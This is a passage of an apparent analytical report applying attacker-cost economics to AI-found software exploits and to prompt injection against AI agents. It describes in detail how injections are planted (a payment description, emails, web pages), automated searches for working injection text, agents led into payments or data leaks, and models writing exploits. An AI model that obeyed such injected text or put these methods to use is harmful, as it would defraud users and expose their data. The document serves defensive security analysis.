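Neither a filter on attachments nor a limit on outgoing mail has to be perfect to be worth having. If it makes an attack cost more than the attacker can expect to gain, a rational attacker will leave the company alone. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives the condition under which someone who attacks for money will go ahead:

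*E*(*G*) − *C* > 0

Here *E*(*G*) is the average gain from an attack, counting failed attacks, and *C* is the average cost, including the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into money. A defence may make attacks unprofitable by blocking only some of them, which lowers the average gain, or by only slowing attackers down, which raises the average cost.

The condition protects nobody if the possible gain is unlimited or attacks are free, because the defender then has to block every attack. Herley considers both cases unrealistic. He argues that if any attack were free, criminals would run it against everybody all the time, and spam would swamp all other traffic.

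### Why most weak targets escape

Around 2011, about two billion people used the internet, and most of them ignored most security advice. In one survey, 90 percent of respondents reused passwords across accounts. Yet estimates put the share of users whose accounts were hijacked each year below 5 percent. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why this share was so low, since an attacker looking for a weak link should have found one for almost every user.

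They answer that criminals who attack in bulk have to make a profit on average, so an attack that works on some people may still not be worthwhile. Knowing a dog's name may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the information is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes $2 of work to learn one dog's name, that one person in ten uses it as a password, and that one in fifty of those accounts yields $500. Among a million people, the attacker could rob 2,000 and collect $1 million, but would spend $2 million learning the names, so those 2,000 people escape even though each would be easy to rob.

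A user facing one determined attacker is only as safe as their weakest defence, but an attacker who targets many users earns an amount that depends on all their defences combined, which resembles Varian's total-effort case. A bad habit may therefore do little harm as long as few people share it.

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) separates attacks by how their cost grows with the number of victims. Sending a fraudulent email is scalable because reaching twice as many people costs hardly any more. Researching each victim and writing a personal message costs about twice as much when the number of victims doubles. An attacker who works this way reaches far fewer people, so must choose victims worth much more than average. That is possible only if a few people have most of the value and the attacker can tell who they are.

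Those victims are hard to pick out. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the attacker breaks even if one attack in 20 succeeds. Herley shows that the attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). By comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

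Thieves also have to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves relied on "money mules", people who received a transfer and forwarded the money irreversibly. Each mule was useful only once or twice before the transfers started to bounce. Herley concluded that the supply of mules limited this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords did.

He recommended that everyone defend against scalable attacks, since these reach everyone, and that most people ignore attacks that require effort for each target unless clear evidence shows that criminals profit from them. For a company, this advice supports a cheap baseline for every account and extra protection for the few whose value an outsider can see. The advice helps little with the forgotten test application at Microsoft, whose value was not obvious even to its owner.

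### Targets that are worth the trouble

The same condition protects a bank, a ministry or an AI company much less. If one attempt in 100 succeeds and a success is worth $10 million, an attacker can afford to spend up to $100,000 on each attempt. Raising the cost of an attempt from $2 to $200 would make attacks based on dogs' names unprofitable but would hardly deter this attacker. Florêncio and Herley concede that some high-value users may face an attacker who looks for their weakest link.

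Herley's analysis covers only people who attack for money, and state groups usually have other aims. Storm-0558 had no need to sell the US government mail it read in 2023, so the difficulty of making money from stolen access did not protect the victims. It also had little reason to switch to an easier mailbox, since no other mailbox held the same messages. A state's skilled staff can still work on only so many targets at once, and a secret flaw may become useless once somebody notices an attack that relies on it. But these limits mostly reduce how many targets a state attacks, so they do little to protect the few it wants most.

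The condition also depends on prices that can change. If a program could find each dog's name for ten cents, the attack in the example would cost $100,000 and still bring in $1 million. Many attacks did not scale because people had to do part of the work by hand, and language models can now do some of that work.

### Putting a price on an exploit

To use the condition, a defender needs to estimate *C*. For attacks on software flaws, one candidate is the price that brokers pay for exploits. These brokers buy working attacks from the people who develop them and resell them, often to governments. The price reflects both finding the flaw and making the attack reliable. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that reliability matters because an attacker may get only one attempt.

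The prices brokers advertise for exploits are a poor measure of an attacker's cost. An advertised price is only an offer, and most sales are secret. The price can rise because more customers want an exploit, even if it has become no harder to develop. It also leaves out what the buyer spends on choosing victims and avoiding detection. An attacker who uses a published flaw against a company that hasn't installed the fix may not need a broker.

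Expert time is a more direct measure of difficulty, but people tend to report successful searches and forget failed ones. The fee for running an AI model is easy to record and can include the failures, but it leaves out the work of setting up the search and checking the results, and it may be out of date within months.

Unlike most other attack costs, an exploit is also something the attacker pays for once and can use many times. Herley cites a market that paid roughly $100 to $180 for every thousand infected computers in rich countries. At those prices, an attacker who spent $20,000 finding a flaw would have to infect between 111,000 and 200,000 computers to break even. If the search cost $2,000, between 11,000 and 20,000 would be enough. Cheaper searches would therefore make it worthwhile to attack less popular software. These prices are more than a decade old, and ransomware has since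 made some victims worth far more to attackers.

### What Mythos Preview achieved

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published results from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. The results include some figures for these costs.

| Target | Result | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | A way to crash machines remotely, and several dozen other findings | About 1,000 runs, under $20,000 |
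| FFmpeg, a video library | A 16-year-old flaw that would be hard to exploit, and several others | Several hundred runs, about $10,000 |
| FreeBSD, an operating system | A working exploit that gives an outsider full control of some servers | Several hours |
| Linux kernel, attacked remotely | Flaws, but no working exploit | Several thousand scans |
| Linux kernel, attacked by a local user | Nearly a dozen working exploits that chain two to four flaws | Not given |
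| A virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language | A flaw, but no working exploit | Not given |

A virtual machine monitor keeps the customers of a cloud service apart when they share a computer. The one in the table has a flaw in one of the few operations that its language cannot check. Android's single Rust flaw was also in this kind of operation. A malicious customer could easily use the monitor's flaw to crash the shared computer, but the model could not use it to take control.

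Mythos Preview improved most over Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, at turning flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, but exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The tests left out Firefox's sandbox and other defences, so these results don't show that a web page could take over someone's computer. Carlini and colleagues report that the model escaped browser sandboxes in separate work, but they withheld the details because those flaws had not yet been fixed.

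Carlini and colleagues also gave the model 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025, all with fixes available. It selected 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. Two of the exploits give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. One cost under $1,000 and the other under $2,000, and the model finished each within a day. The researchers picked those two to demonstrate the model's abilities, so the costs may not be typical. In a few cases, the model also referred to exploits already published by others.

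Skill is also part of the attacker's cost, and attackers seem to need less of it now too. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a remote attack and had a working one the next morning. Professional testers said some exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.

All of this comes from the model's developer, Anthropic, which chose what to publish. More than 99 percent of the flaws had no fix at the time, so outsiders could not examine them. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some of the withheld reports, which will let others confirm later that it had them in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a fingerprint doesn't show that a report is correct.

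### Outside checks

Two academic benchmarks offer better evidence. ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Bugcrowd, tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. V8's own sandbox is switched on, and programs score the attacks. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview took full control of the V8 process for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so for any flaw under the same conditions, although one did for two flaws with its own private software. Anthropic ran the trials of its models, and the researchers checked the records.

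ExploitGym, a test from several universities, covers 898 known flaws in a wider range of software. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded by using the intended flaw 157 times (17 percent), and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times. The basic version switches off security protections such as the V8 sandbox, so it measures skill at exploitation but not how well those protections work.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also concluded that Mythos Preview was a big advance in exploit development and much better at it than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It relied partly on the same two benchmarks and on Anthropic's own analyses, so its agreement adds only a little evidence. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that the model is better than others at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. Both judgements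 can be right, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and Carlini and colleagues themselves say that older models were already very good at finding flaws. The evidence for a sudden fall in cost is much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

Herley's condition also depends on the attacker's gain, which can be worryingly large for smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Anyone can look up how much money a contract holds, and a thief who exploits it gets the money directly, so attackers don't need to guess who is rich or recruit mules. Cheng and colleagues tested models on simulations of 12 contracts that attackers had exploited in 2026. With eight tries at each, Mythos Preview exploited all 12, for a simulated $35 million. The next best model took about $20 million. Twelve contracts is a small sample, and a couple of large ones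 could account for most of the total, but these gains are far larger than the $2,000 for an exploit.

### Do hard barriers keep their value?

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken defences that make an attack "tedious, rather than impossible", because a model gets through tedious steps quickly and many copies can run at once. They expect hard barriers to remain important. Some arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose an attack has to get past *n* defences, and each fails independently with probability *p* at every attempt. The chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

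1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*.

An attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting past three defences that each stop 90 percent of attempts, and one who tries 10,000 times is almost certain to succeed. Adding a fourth such defence brings the chance for 10,000 attempts back to 63 percent. Each added layer therefore still helps, but the defender needs another one whenever attackers can make ten times as many attempts for the same effort. If one trick gets past several layers, the defender needs more layers still.

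Repeated attempts don't wear down a hard barrier in the same way. The model's failure to exploit Linux remotely seems to fit this, because Carlini and colleagues attribute it to the kernel's layered defences. However, they don't say which layers stopped the model or whether those layers were barriers or friction. The result also comes from only one model, and a better one might succeed.

The attacks by local users fit the claim less well. One of the hard barriers that Carlini and colleagues name is the random placement of the kernel in memory (address randomisation), which an attacker usually needs a second flaw to get past. But Mythos Preview found a second flaw, and a third and fourth, where necessary. It also found a place where the kernel exposes an address by design. A barrier of this kind adds the work of finding another flaw, and AI has been reducing that work.

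Herley also valued address randomisation because each machine's memory is arranged differently, so an attacker can't simply repeat the same steps on all of them. This turns a scalable attack into one that needs separate work for each victim. This benefit will probably shrink too if a model can do that work cheaply.

A barrier may also be missing where people assume it exists. Anthropic's researchers initially thought the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw might be unexploitable, because a standard protection should have blocked the attack. The protection did not cover the vulnerable code (in Anderson's terms, it was not always invoked), and the researchers learned this only when the model's exploit worked.

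The distinction between friction and hard barriers is therefore useful but too coarse to predict which defences will last, because the number of flaws in a barrier matters more than its type. Easier searching gains an attacker little against seL4's verified kernel, where there may be nothing to find. A sandbox built from a large amount of unverified code is more like friction that takes a lot of effort to overcome. On ExploitBench, V8's sandbox and the difficulty of the flaws together stopped Mythos Preview from taking full control in 20 of 41 cases, which is a real benefit but falls far short of making full control impossible.

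### Cheap searches and slow repairs

Defenders can run the same searches as attackers. Carlini and colleagues were struck that a model can examine essentially every important file, even those that people skip because they assume somebody has already checked them. This weakens the objection that broad coverage spreads effort too thinly, at least when the effort is looking for flaws. It also makes neglected components less safe, because an attacker who once ignored an obscure program that would take weeks to study may not ignore it if a model can search it for $1,000.

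Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. Anthropic (2026) maintains a public dashboard of flaws that its models, including Mythos Preview and others of similar ability, have found in open-source software. Openwall (2026) quoted the dashboard's figures for May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
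| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about 3. The share fixed will probably rise, since many reports are recent and, according to Anthropic, maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some reports also don't need a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an outside review and warns that these may include false positives. However, a fix counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if few users have installed it.

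There is disagreement about how many of the findings are worth fixing. Outside security firms judged 94.2 percent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be valid, but Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. When VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public ledger after five months, it found more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. It also cited curl, a widely used program for transferring data, where five reported findings turned out to be one confirmed vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives. One project can't settle the question, but every wrong report takes time a maintainer could have spent on repairs.

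People are the bottleneck at each stage. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and at least 28,000 of them had not been reviewed by an outside firm or sent to a maintainer. Several maintainers had already asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Attackers can skip nearly all of this work, because they can try a candidate flaw right away and don't have to write a fix that leaves the rest of the program working.

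A software fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, which they can then use against anyone who hasn't updated. For this reason, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, consider such flaws in some ways more dangerous than unknown ones. The problem is older than AI. Ransbotham and Mitra, in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, studied attacks on 333 flaws from 2006 and 2007. Attacks spread about 12 days sooner when a flaw became public immediately, and publishing the pattern that defenders use to recognise an attack also sped them up. Attackers now need less time. Mythos Preview wrote one of its Linux exploits in half a day, while the median repair of a flaw in CISA's catalogue took 43 days in 2025.

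Defenders should therefore search broadly for flaws, since searching takes little effort, but repair is slow, so they have to concentrate on fixing a few. A maintainer with 40 reports and time to fix five has to rank them, and the obvious ones to fix first are those that let an outsider reach something privileged.

Barriers between components also make each repair more valuable. Suppose defenders fix 80 percent of a program's usable flaws, chosen at random. An attack that depends on one particular flaw still has a 20 percent chance of working, while an attack that has to chain three has a 0.8 percent chance. If they fix only 10 percent, the chances are 90 and 73 percent. These figures don't give the overall risk, because the attacker can look for a different chain. But they suggest that barriers don't replace repairs. If defenders fix very few flaws, an attacker who can find flaws easily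 can probably assemble the three needed to get past the barriers.

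## Does attacker-cost reasoning hold for prompt injection?

A software exploit takes work to find, and a maintainer can patch the flaw it depends on. A prompt injection is only text, and no patch reliably stops a model from following it. Herley's condition that the average gain must exceed the average cost still applies to anyone who attacks for money. But an injection attempt costs almost nothing, and the gain depends mostly on what the hijacked agent can do.

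### The price of an attempt

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, showed how cheap a prompt injection attempt can be. In a security test for Bunq, a digital bank, they transferred €0.02 to a target account and put instructions in the payment's description. If the account's owner then asked the bank's AI assistant about recent transactions, the assistant would read the description and could show the owner a convincing phishing message.

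Writing a prompt injection takes little skill. One that succeeded in a public contest read like a hurried note from a colleague. If an injection fails, the attacker can reword it or have a language model produce a hundred versions.

The defender may also pay for the computing. Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* describes a challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to Fernando Irarrázaval's assistant, trying to make it reveal a secret. Running the model cost $500, or about 8 cents an email, and the senders paid none of it.

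Copies of a model are identical apart from the instructions and tools that each company adds, so attackers may be able to reuse a text that hijacks one company's assistant against thousands of others. This makes prompt injection a scalable attack in Herley's sense.

### How a cheap attack can lose money

None of this guarantees a profit. The text has to reach an agent, the agent has to obey it, and the agent must have access to something the attacker can use. If the attacker spends *F* on preparing and placing the text, a share *v* of the agents that read it hold something valuable, a share *p* of those obey, and each success yields *G*, then the attacker breaks even after

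*N* = *F* / (*p* × *v* × *G*)

reads. Suppose a planted text costs $500, every agent that reads it can make payments, one in 1,000 obeys, and each success yields $5. The attacker then needs 100,000 reads to break even. If only one agent in ten can make payments, the attacker needs a million.

The attacker may also have to work without feedback. Someone who emails a company's assistant usually can't tell whether the model ignored the text, a filter removed it, or no employee ever asked about that email, which makes it hard to know what to change in the next version.

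But the average success rate can badly understate the danger from one particular text. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the same instructions worked in 24 of 25 runs, although an authorised user had pasted them in. A planted text that worked that often would recover its cost after about 104 reads by agents that can make payments. An attacker who can test texts in advance will publish only one that works.

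### A hundred tries at the same target

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that, on a benchmark by the company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1 percent of the time on single attempts and around 5 to 6 percent of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt succeeded 0.1 percent of the time and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5 percent. The reported rate is lower, although one might have expected it to be higher because an adaptive attacker learns from failures.

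One possible explanation is that the attempts are correlated, because some situations are much harder to exploit than others. Suppose that in 93 percent of situations no attempt ever works, and that in the other 7 percent each attempt works 1.4 percent of the time. A single attempt still works about 0.1 percent of the time on average, but 100 attempts succeed in only 5.3 percent of situations. The difference is much larger after 1,000 attempts, which succeed in 7 percent of situations here but would succeed in 63 percent if they were independent.

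Rounding could also explain the gap. A true rate of 0.055 percent would round to 0.1 percent, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would succeed 5.4 percent of the time. The single attempts may also have used stronger texts than the ones an adaptive attacker starts with. The two published numbers therefore aren't enough to determine whether attackers stop benefiting from more attempts after the first 100. To find out, testers would have to run thousands of attempts and publish the success rate at each stage.

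### When failures give the attacker away

Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice. Each attempt can succeed, with probability *p*, or fail and alert the defender, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. If an alert ends the attack, the chance of succeeding first is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

An attacker who is never noticed and never stops will eventually succeed. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success and the attacker is stopped once noticed, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 9.1 percent when the defender notices 1 percent of failures, and to 1.0 percent when the defender notices 10 percent. Detection can therefore protect a system without making any single attempt more expensive.

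The calculation assumes that the attacker loses something with each alert. If the defender only blocks the sender's address, the attacker can open another. When the defender notices 10 percent of failures, an attacker with 70 addresses has an even chance of succeeding from at least one of them. The attack on Bunq's assistant would cost a criminal more than €0.02, because each attempt risks a bank account, which is normally in somebody's name and is harder to replace than an email address.

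Attackers can also practice where the target's defenders never see their failed attempts. If the target uses a commercial assistant, anyone can buy the same product, attack their own copy until an injection works, and send the target only that one.

A successful injection may be even harder to notice than a failed one. Anthropic points out that once injected text has made an agent send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. It therefore prefers to inspect tool outputs before the model reads them, even though this slows the agent down and misses some attacks.

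### What determined attackers achieved

The strongest evidence that model-layer defences fail against determined attackers comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and the rest to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the paper's attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

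In most of the prompt-injection tests, a program searched for text that would make the injection succeed. One language model proposed new versions, a second scored how close each came to succeeding, and the best ones guided the next round, up to a limit of 800 queries to the target. The table gives results for two models on AgentDojo scenarios. "Success" means the search found a working text for a scenario, and the query columns give the median number of queries that successful searches needed. "Tasks completed" is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro finished.

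| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: success | Queries | Tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% | 38 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% | 76 |
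| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% | 110 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% | 82 |

Nasr and colleagues say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence is to break, but the query counts give a rough idea. If a query costs 10 cents, a little more than Irarrázaval paid per email, the median successful attack on undefended Gemini costs $1.30. PIGuard raises this to $4.60. These medians understate the cost of a success because they leave out failed attacks. An attacker who used all 800 queries on each failed attack would pay roughly $37 per success against PIGuard.

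That is a large proportional increase, but the amount is still trivial next to the $1,000 to $2,000 cost of Mythos Preview's Linux exploits. PIGuard also nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. Switching to GPT-5 Mini without an added defence raised the attacker's cost per success to about $32 with almost no drop in completed tasks, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the best filter.

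Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, an average of $500 for each of its 40 challenges. Participants defeated every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69 percent of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 percent. The prize money probably understates what the work was worth, since hundreds of people competed and most won nothing.

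Most individual submissions failed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1 percent succeeded without a defence and 0.4 percent with MELON. By this measure MELON was very effective, although some attackers still got through. The comparison is rough, because skilled participants could choose where to spend their time. For another model, the success rate rose from 9.3 to 23.8 percent when PromptGuard was added, even though the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

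The conditions favoured the attackers. Human participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and the program had access to a filter's confidence score. There was no penalty for failing. Knowledge of the defence also helped. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without that knowledge and 95 percent of the time with it.

The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues suspect that several separate searches would do better than one long one. This somewhat supports the view that attempts are correlated, although here the cause may be that the search program got stuck on one idea rather than that nobody could exploit the situation.

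Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results are therefore evidence against relying on the model layer, but not against limiting what an agent can do.

### What it took ordinary contestants

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest from which Cheng and Tsao took their attacks. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants submitted 208,095 different texts, some more than once. They knew which defence they faced and learned which steps of each attempt had worked, but they couldn't see the assistant's replies. As in *The Attacker Moves Second*, there was no penalty for failing.

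In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 submissions, or less than 1 percent, succeeded completely. Counting teams instead of submissions gives a different result. The middle column below shows the share of teams that eventually got GPT-4o-mini to send out a confidential figure. The last column averages over all difficulty levels and includes only teams that succeeded.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success |
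|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – |
| TaskTracker, which monitors the model's internal activity | 44% | 159 |
| A second model that judges each email | 32% | 506 |
| All of these together | 17% | – |

Attackers therefore had to work harder against the stronger defence, needing nearly six times as many attempts on average to beat the judge as to beat the classifier. Results varied widely between teams, with some succeeding quickly and others needing thousands of attempts.

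Attacks that evaded the detectors were also weaker. The assistant tried to send an email in response to 19 percent of the submissions that a detector caught, but only 4 percent of those that no detector caught. Texts forceful enough to control the assistant were apparently easier to detect.

The extra attempts would matter much more if a failure could end the attack. If each failure had a 1 percent chance of doing so, an attacker who had to fail 89 times before succeeding would have a 41 percent chance of lasting that long, while one who had to fail 506 times would have a 0.6 percent chance. A judge that forces attackers to make more attempts and a security team that acts on alerts therefore protect far more together than separately.

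Security teams can't treat every alert as proof of an attack, though. The contest's detectors caught about half of the submissions that reached the assistant, so a rule that blocked senders after one alert would let only 3 percent of attackers send five emails without being blocked. But the organisers had set the classifiers to raise false alarms on just under 5 percent of harmless emails. At 5 percent, a genuine customer who sent 20 emails would have a 64 percent chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

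In the contest's second phase, nobody defeated GPT-4o-mini when all the improved defences were active. But Nasr and colleagues concluded that adding more filters doesn't solve the underlying problem. The findings probably differ because the two studies tested different attackers. Abdelnabi and colleagues measured what a few hundred contestants could do in five weeks, while Nasr and colleagues gave attacking programs and people almost every advantage. A company worried about casual attackers can take some reassurance from the contest, but a bank or ministry should give more weight to *The Attacker Moves Second*.

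### Attacks that carry over to other models

If an injection works on several models, an attacker can develop it on a cheap one and use it on the target. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested attacks from a contest, unchanged, on models that had not been part of it. The attacks succeeded 58 percent of the time against GPT-4o, 47 percent against GPT-5 mini and 22.8 percent against GPT-5 with its highest reasoning setting. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, 32 percent succeeded, compared with less than 5 percent of attacks on older benchmarks.

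Attacks also worked on other tasks. On GPT-4o, the same texts succeeded 37 percent of the time against a simple coding agent. After a language model rewrote them for new goals, they succeeded 28 percent of the time at uploading a file and 45 percent at deleting calendar entries.

These rates depend on which contest entries the researchers replayed and how they set up the assistant, so they don't measure how likely an ordinary new text is to succeed. Cheng and Tsao started from the same contest and found that 2.8 percent of their selected attacks worked on gpt-5-mini, compared with 47 percent here. A company therefore can't estimate its own risk from either number, even if it uses that model.

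Abdelnabi and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques from the contest. Ninety (18 percent) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2 percent) worked on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 didn't revise the attacks that failed, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. Even without revision, a single batch produced working attacks on the more resistant model at almost no labour cost.

### Injections on the public web

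If attempts take so few resources, criminals should already be making them. Google looked for evidence in Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The company's researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, had a language model judge whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection.

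Many of the remaining injections were pranks, requests about how to summarise a page, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number tried to steal data, and several tried to delete the reader's files. Google considered them unsophisticated and thought most came from individuals experimenting or playing pranks. It found few signs of the advanced methods security researchers published in 2025.

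The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying count, so the rise could be from a very small base. The search also missed most social media, private email and any injection with unusual wording, which are what a careful criminal would be most likely to use.

Google attributes the low sophistication of attacks to high effort and low reward. Injection used to be difficult, and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. Google expects both conditions to change, because agents are becoming more capable and attackers are using AI to automate their work. On this view, serious attacks are rare because attackers gain little from them, and developers are raising those gains with every useful tool they give an agent.

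The security company Forcepoint found more direct attempts at fraud. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one that gave an agent complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests that people were sharing tools, but that neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

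Another security company, Zscaler, found a website that asked agents to pay a fake licence fee in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that Zscaler tested the site on 26 models in a sealed-off environment, and four paid. Zscaler suspects that the attacker kept such requests between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested.

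If agents were spread evenly across those 26 models and all had wallets, a $500 campaign earning $5 per success would break even after 650 reads. Apparently no agent made such a payment, which suggests that very few of the agents reading the page could pay. Their inability to pay will protect against these attacks less as more people give agents access to money.

Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* describes a much larger loss. According to the article, someone used the chatbot Grok in 2026 to pass a hidden instruction to Bankrbot, an automated system with access to cryptocurrency wallets. Bankrbot then transferred tokens worth about $200,000, which the attacker sold. The article repeats another website's account, so the theft is unconfirmed.

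Demonstrations by researchers are much more common than reports of losses. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July. Such demonstrations prove that an attack is possible, but not that anyone can make money from it. The lack of confirmed losses doesn't prove that agents are safe either, since victims may not notice an attack or may prefer not to report it. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that by August criminals were developing tools for attacking agents through prompt injection.

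### Costlier attacks or a failing grade

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns an agent that can browse the web from inside a user's own browser, often while logged in to the user's accounts. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, and compares it to scams aimed at people. Its defence relies largely on making attacks "increasingly difficult and costly".

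OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacker proposes a text, and a simulator shows how the agent would reason and act after reading it. The attacker revises the text and tries again before settling on a final version. Training rewards the attacker for success. In one case, the attacker planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

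OpenAI then trains the agent to resist whatever the attacker discovers. OpenAI hopes to stay ahead of outside attackers because they can't see the agent's full reasoning and have less computing power. The plan is sensible, but OpenAI published no attack success rates from before and after the training, so readers can't tell how much harder attacks have become.

Willison (2025) had objected to this approach two months earlier in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, a reply to OpenAI's head of security. He argued that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will find whatever gets past the defence. He also compared prompt injection with SQL injection, which parameterised queries stop completely when programmers use them correctly. If a programmer makes a mistake, fixing it restores full protection. Willison thought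 it reasonable to expect the same of a defence against prompt injection.

The arithmetic supports him if 99 percent refers to attempts. An attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting past a defence that stops 99 percent of them. But if the defence stops every attempt in 99 percent of situations, trying again doesn't help the attacker in those situations. Developers who claim 99 percent should say whether they mean attempts or situations.

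Irarrázaval's challenge is some evidence for OpenAI's side, and Willison himself described the result as surprising. None of the 6,000 emails extracted the secret from the assistant, which used Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit instructions against injection. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate was probably below 0.05 percent. But the 2,000 participants averaged only about three attempts, far fewer than the typical successful team needed in the LLMail-Inject contest.

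Willison also accepts that OpenAI has an advantage because it can monitor all its users at once. Once somebody notices a text that works on every copy of the agent, OpenAI can block it for every copy. Suppose a text that works 96 percent of the time reaches 50 agents a day and earns $5 from each success. It brings in $240 a day, so an attacker who spent $500 on it needs a little over two days to break even. If OpenAI blocks it within one day, the attacker loses money. If each success is worth $5,000, the first one more than covers the $500, however quickly OpenAI reacts.

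OpenAI's approach should work best against attackers who need many small successes. They must reach many users, which gives the company more chances to notice them, and victims can often recover the few dollars they lose. Willison is right about attackers who need only one success against a valuable target, especially if they can practise on their own copy of the system and the damage is permanent. He is also right about attackers who don't care about money, such as a foreign intelligence service that wants one official's mail.

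### Lowering the gain

Both sides recommend limiting what the agent can access. OpenAI advises people to leave the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require them, and Willison calls this option "very smart". In Herley's terms, staying logged out reduces the attacker's gain but doesn't change the cost of an attempt.

Suppose an attacker makes 100 adaptive attempts against one company's assistant and succeeds 5.5 percent of the time, as on Gray Swan's benchmark. The table shows the attacker's average profit for different limits on how much they can gain from hijacking the assistant, if the 100 attempts cost $500 or $5 in total.

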